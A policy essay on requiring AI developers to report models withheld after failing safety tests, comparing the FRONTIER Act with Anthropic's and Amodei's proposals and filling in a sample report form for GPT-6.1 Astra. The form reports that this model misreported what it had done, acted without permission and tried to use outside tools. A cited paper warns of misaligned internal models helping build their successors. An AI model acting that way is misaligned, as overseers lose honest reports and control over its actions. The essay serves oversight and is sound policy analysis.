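The developer in the hypothetical would therefore need a risk assessment even if it never planned a launch. An evaluator working in the developer's offices would probably hear about the cancellation the same way other staff do.

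The waiting period would also require some record of unreleased models. Nobody can enforce a 60-day wait without knowing when it began, so a developer would have to report when it finished each covered model. Amodei apparently intends the wait to slow automated AI research, but officials could also use the completion dates to see which finished models never went on sale.

News accounts of the plan do not describe what companies would have to publish. thezvi supports independent audits of the risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a determined company could not game. According to thezvi, the embedded evaluators are also not getting quite what the companies promised, because companies worry about their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees most of a company's work may still miss a model that the company considers secret.

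| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release, incidents, and fixed dates for internal use | New models, incidents and periodic evaluations | Release, internal training and internal use |
| Content | Risk assessments, test results, assessors' findings | Test results, evaluators' findings | Risk assessments and required tests |
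| Recipient | The public, the Commerce Department, state attorneys general who opt in | The public and the Commerce Department | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company |
| Timing | By release; every 3 months for internal use; at least every 6 months for assessors | 72 hours after an evaluator finds an imminent risk | A wait of 60 to 90 days before use in improving later models |
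| Publication | Redacted reports, but confidential internal-use summaries | Transparency reports | Not described in news accounts |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | A judge may halt the model; news accounts give no fines | The government may block training or use |
| Model tested, then withheld | No public report of its own; the assessor may find it | No specific duty; an evaluator may find it | Needs an assessment; evaluators would probably know |
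| State law | Overrides it on disclosure, audits and incidents; sponsors now favour a federal minimum | Overrides it on the same subjects; Anthropic promises narrower wording | A federal minimum in most areas |

### Whether states could go further

If Congress doesn't require reports on withheld models, a state could, unless federal law forbids it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including the disclosure of test results on catastrophic risks. Under that text, California could not require developers to report a model they cancelled over such a result. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said that the existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones.

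Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would set a minimum standard instead of overriding state laws. More protective state laws would survive. Eleven days later Amodei asked for much the same thing, a considerable change from the draft Anthropic had been circulating the month before.

Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and a state law could be stricter than federal law on one point but laxer on another. For example, a state might require a report on every cancelled model but give developers 15 days to report an incident, where federal law allows three. It would be sensible to compare the laws provision by provision, but Trahan has not released the full text, and a court might have to settle the question.

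### A one-page report

A developer could meet a duty to report a withheld model by filling in the 13-field form below instead of writing a 244-page system card. The right-hand column contains what the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra, mostly from Saachi Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal.

| Field | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|
| 1. Developer and model | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 2. Start of training and total computing used | *Empty* |
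| 3. Intended release | ChatGPT and Codex, within days or weeks of 28 September 2026 |
| 4. Decision and its date | Release cancelled; date of decision *empty* |
| 5. Who decided, and on whose advice | *Empty* |
| 6. What the tests found | Less honest about what it had done; carried on without permission and tried to use outside tools |
| 7. Tests and scores | Worse than GPT-6 Astra; names and scores *empty* |
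| 8. Standard the model missed | *Empty* |
| 9. Outside testers and their findings | *Empty* |
| 10. Use inside the company, before and after the decision | *Empty* |
| 11. Whether models on sale share the fault | GPT-6 Astra did better in both areas; other models *empty* |
| 12. What must change before release | An investigation of the cause and more training; pass mark *empty* |
| 13. What became of the model | OpenAI kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6 |

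Four fields are complete, four are half complete and five are empty. This is one of the best-explained cancellations on record, but the explanation still omits who made the decision and whether employees kept using the model.

OpenAI could presumably complete the form in an afternoon, because its framework provides for written reports to the Safety Advisory Group and someone must have known which tests the model failed. Only fields 2 and 7 require information that would be very valuable to a competitor. Field 10 matters most to people outside the company, because a model that acts outside its limits can do damage from inside the developer's network.

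The FRONTIER Act would let an assessor ask for every answer on this form but would not require OpenAI to give the public any of them.

### Choosing the trigger

The form is no use if a developer can avoid ever having to fill it in.

| Trigger | How a developer could avoid it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A planned launch | Never write the plan down, or call the cancellation a postponement | Models built only for internal use |
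| Training above a certain size | Stay just below the threshold | Capable smaller models |
| Completed safety tests | Leave the tests unfinished, or call them research | Untested models |
| Internal use | Describe the use as testing | Models shelved as soon as they fail |

A planned launch is the weakest trigger for mandatory reporting because managers decide whether a plan exists. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, has a milder form of this problem. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate it, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer that cancelled during the review would already have given the agency access, but the agency might never hear of a model if the developer cancelled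 its release before submitting it.

Training size is much harder to disguise, and a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses it as the threshold for disclosure. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to give the Energy Department code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials would still need to know that a model existed before they could request this material.

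Training size is a difficult basis for reporting rules because developers make many versions of each model. Suppose a base model takes 3 × 10^26 operations and each later version adds 10^25. The FRONTIER Act counts both, so every version totals 3.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the threshold. Fifty experimental versions would be fifty covered models, most of which the developer never considered releasing. If the law counted training runs instead, all fifty would share one entry, which could omit a failed version. GPT-6.1 Astra may well have been a version of this kind.

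The threshold may also become outdated. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model may one day need fewer than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which is far less than the broad rulemaking power that Arnold and Llerena recommend.

If completing a test triggers a report, developers have a reason to test less, as the economic models of disclosure predict. They could also leave an alarming assessment in draft. Fixed reporting dates, like those for the FRONTIER Act's assessors, reduce both problems, because a report is due whether or not the company has finished any tests or assessments.

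Of the possible triggers for reporting, the Apollo Research paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) most directly supports internal use. Charlotte Stix and colleagues argue that developers will first use their most advanced models internally, where a misaligned model could do lasting harm by helping to build its successors. They recommend that companies tell selected outsiders, including governments, about such models. This would cover the hypothetical case, but not a model that the developer switched off as soon as it failed. A shelved model is less dangerous, but a model on sale may still have the same fault.

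No single trigger is good enough, but three of them together cover most of the gaps:

1. The developer registers each training run above the threshold when it begins.
2. It adds an entry for any version that staff use for ordinary work, or that goes through the safety tests the company requires before a release.
3. Six months after those tests or the start of that use, whichever comes first, a version that the company has not released counts as withheld. The company then files the form, whatever it calls the decision.

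Suppose a run begins on 1 March, tests start on 20 July and end badly on 1 August, and nobody has written down a launch date. A rule based on planned launches would never require a report. Under the combined rule, officials know about the run in March, and the form is due on 1 February the following year. If engineers started using the model on 1 June, the form is due on 1 December instead. The company can still call the model "postponed", but it has to say so on the form and explain why.

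Congress could base a pre-release reporting requirement on the FRONTIER Act, which already prohibits large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a registration on file. The registration lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, but not its models.

A company could still lie by leaving a version out, and an auditor can hardly prove that no other versions exist. Sworn statements could be a partial remedy. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal for federal AI charters would have executives sign quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If the registry form also required an executive to swear that the list was complete, one who knew of a missing model would take a personal risk by signing.

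### Who should see the reports, and when

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting dangerous abilities in AI models, similar to the way security researchers report software flaws. A developer or outside tester who discovers a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to people who can prepare defences.

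The system makes good sense for a model that can break into hospital networks, because hospitals need time to repair their software and early publicity would help attackers. It suits GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because no agency can arrange a software repair that protects people from a model that misreports its own work. People who rely on similar models need the warning, and they can act on it only if it is public.

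*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Noam Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with industry and civil society as well as government. Under this proposal, a report on GPT-6.1 Astra could have reached OpenAI's competitors.

There are three main ways to handle publication. Publishing the whole form immediately gives outsiders the best chance to check it, but companies would write it guardedly, with their lawyers' help. Delaying publication by six months would protect most commercial secrets, but customers would learn too late about a fault in the model they are using. The third option is to keep each report confidential and publish annual totals.

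Annual totals of withheld models would be useful for testing the Journal's description of GPT-6.1 Astra as a "rare case". The description would be about right if developers reported two withheld models in a year, but if they reported 40, journalists would know that they had been missing nearly all of them. The FRONTIER Act already provides for annual totals, but only of incidents. Customers could not tell from a total which developer to question, and with perhaps a dozen companies reporting, it may not keep the developers anonymous either.

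Different publication rules for different parts of the form seem better than one rule for all of it. The developer could publish fields 1, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 11 within 30 days, and most of the others after six months. Anything that would help an attacker would go only to the government. The public would then learn the finding, the standard and the person responsible while the information is still useful.

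### Objections

A report on a model that can design a pathogen might help someone to design one. That is a reason to leave out the method, which the form does not ask for. An attacker would learn very little from "The model gave expert-level help in our biological weapons tests." The government's copy is a more serious worry, because a collection of every developer's worst results would be an obvious target for spies. Officials could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices instead of storing it. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers require their compliance auditors to do this.

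Companies have real trade secrets in their training methods and test results, and the FRONTIER Act would let them remove these from what they publish. They would have to describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, but they might still call everything a secret. The bill would let federal and state officials have a redaction in an assessor's report reviewed within 30 days. It has no such procedure for the developer's own transparency report, although the under secretary would get a full copy. A reporting law for withheld models should copy the review procedure for assessors' reports and specify that the existence of a withheld model is not a trade secret.

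Few start-ups train models with 10^26 operations, so most wouldn't need a compliance department that only a much larger company could afford. The expensive duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. If a licensed assessor cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.6% of annual AI spending for a company at that minimum. The form would take a few hours of staff time. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will eventually reach the 10^26 threshold, which is a fair argument for letting officials raise it.

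Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a version of this charge in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), arguing that rules aimed only at labs with large legal teams let those labs write the rules and keep out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

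The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Anthropic wrote its own bill, under which developers would pay evaluators who needed no licence. A long waiting period or a system of federal charters could also protect established companies. But capture can make rules too weak as well as too strict, and most critics of Anthropic's draft thought it was too weak.

A duty to report withheld models would be hard to use to keep out competitors, because it would fall mainly on the largest developers and would not stop anyone from training or selling a model. It would also give officials information without the power to block a model, which partly answers Le Pogam's complaint. Officials could still misuse the information, for example by leaking a bad result from a company the president dislikes. Publishing the main findings on the same schedule for every developer would leave them less to leak.
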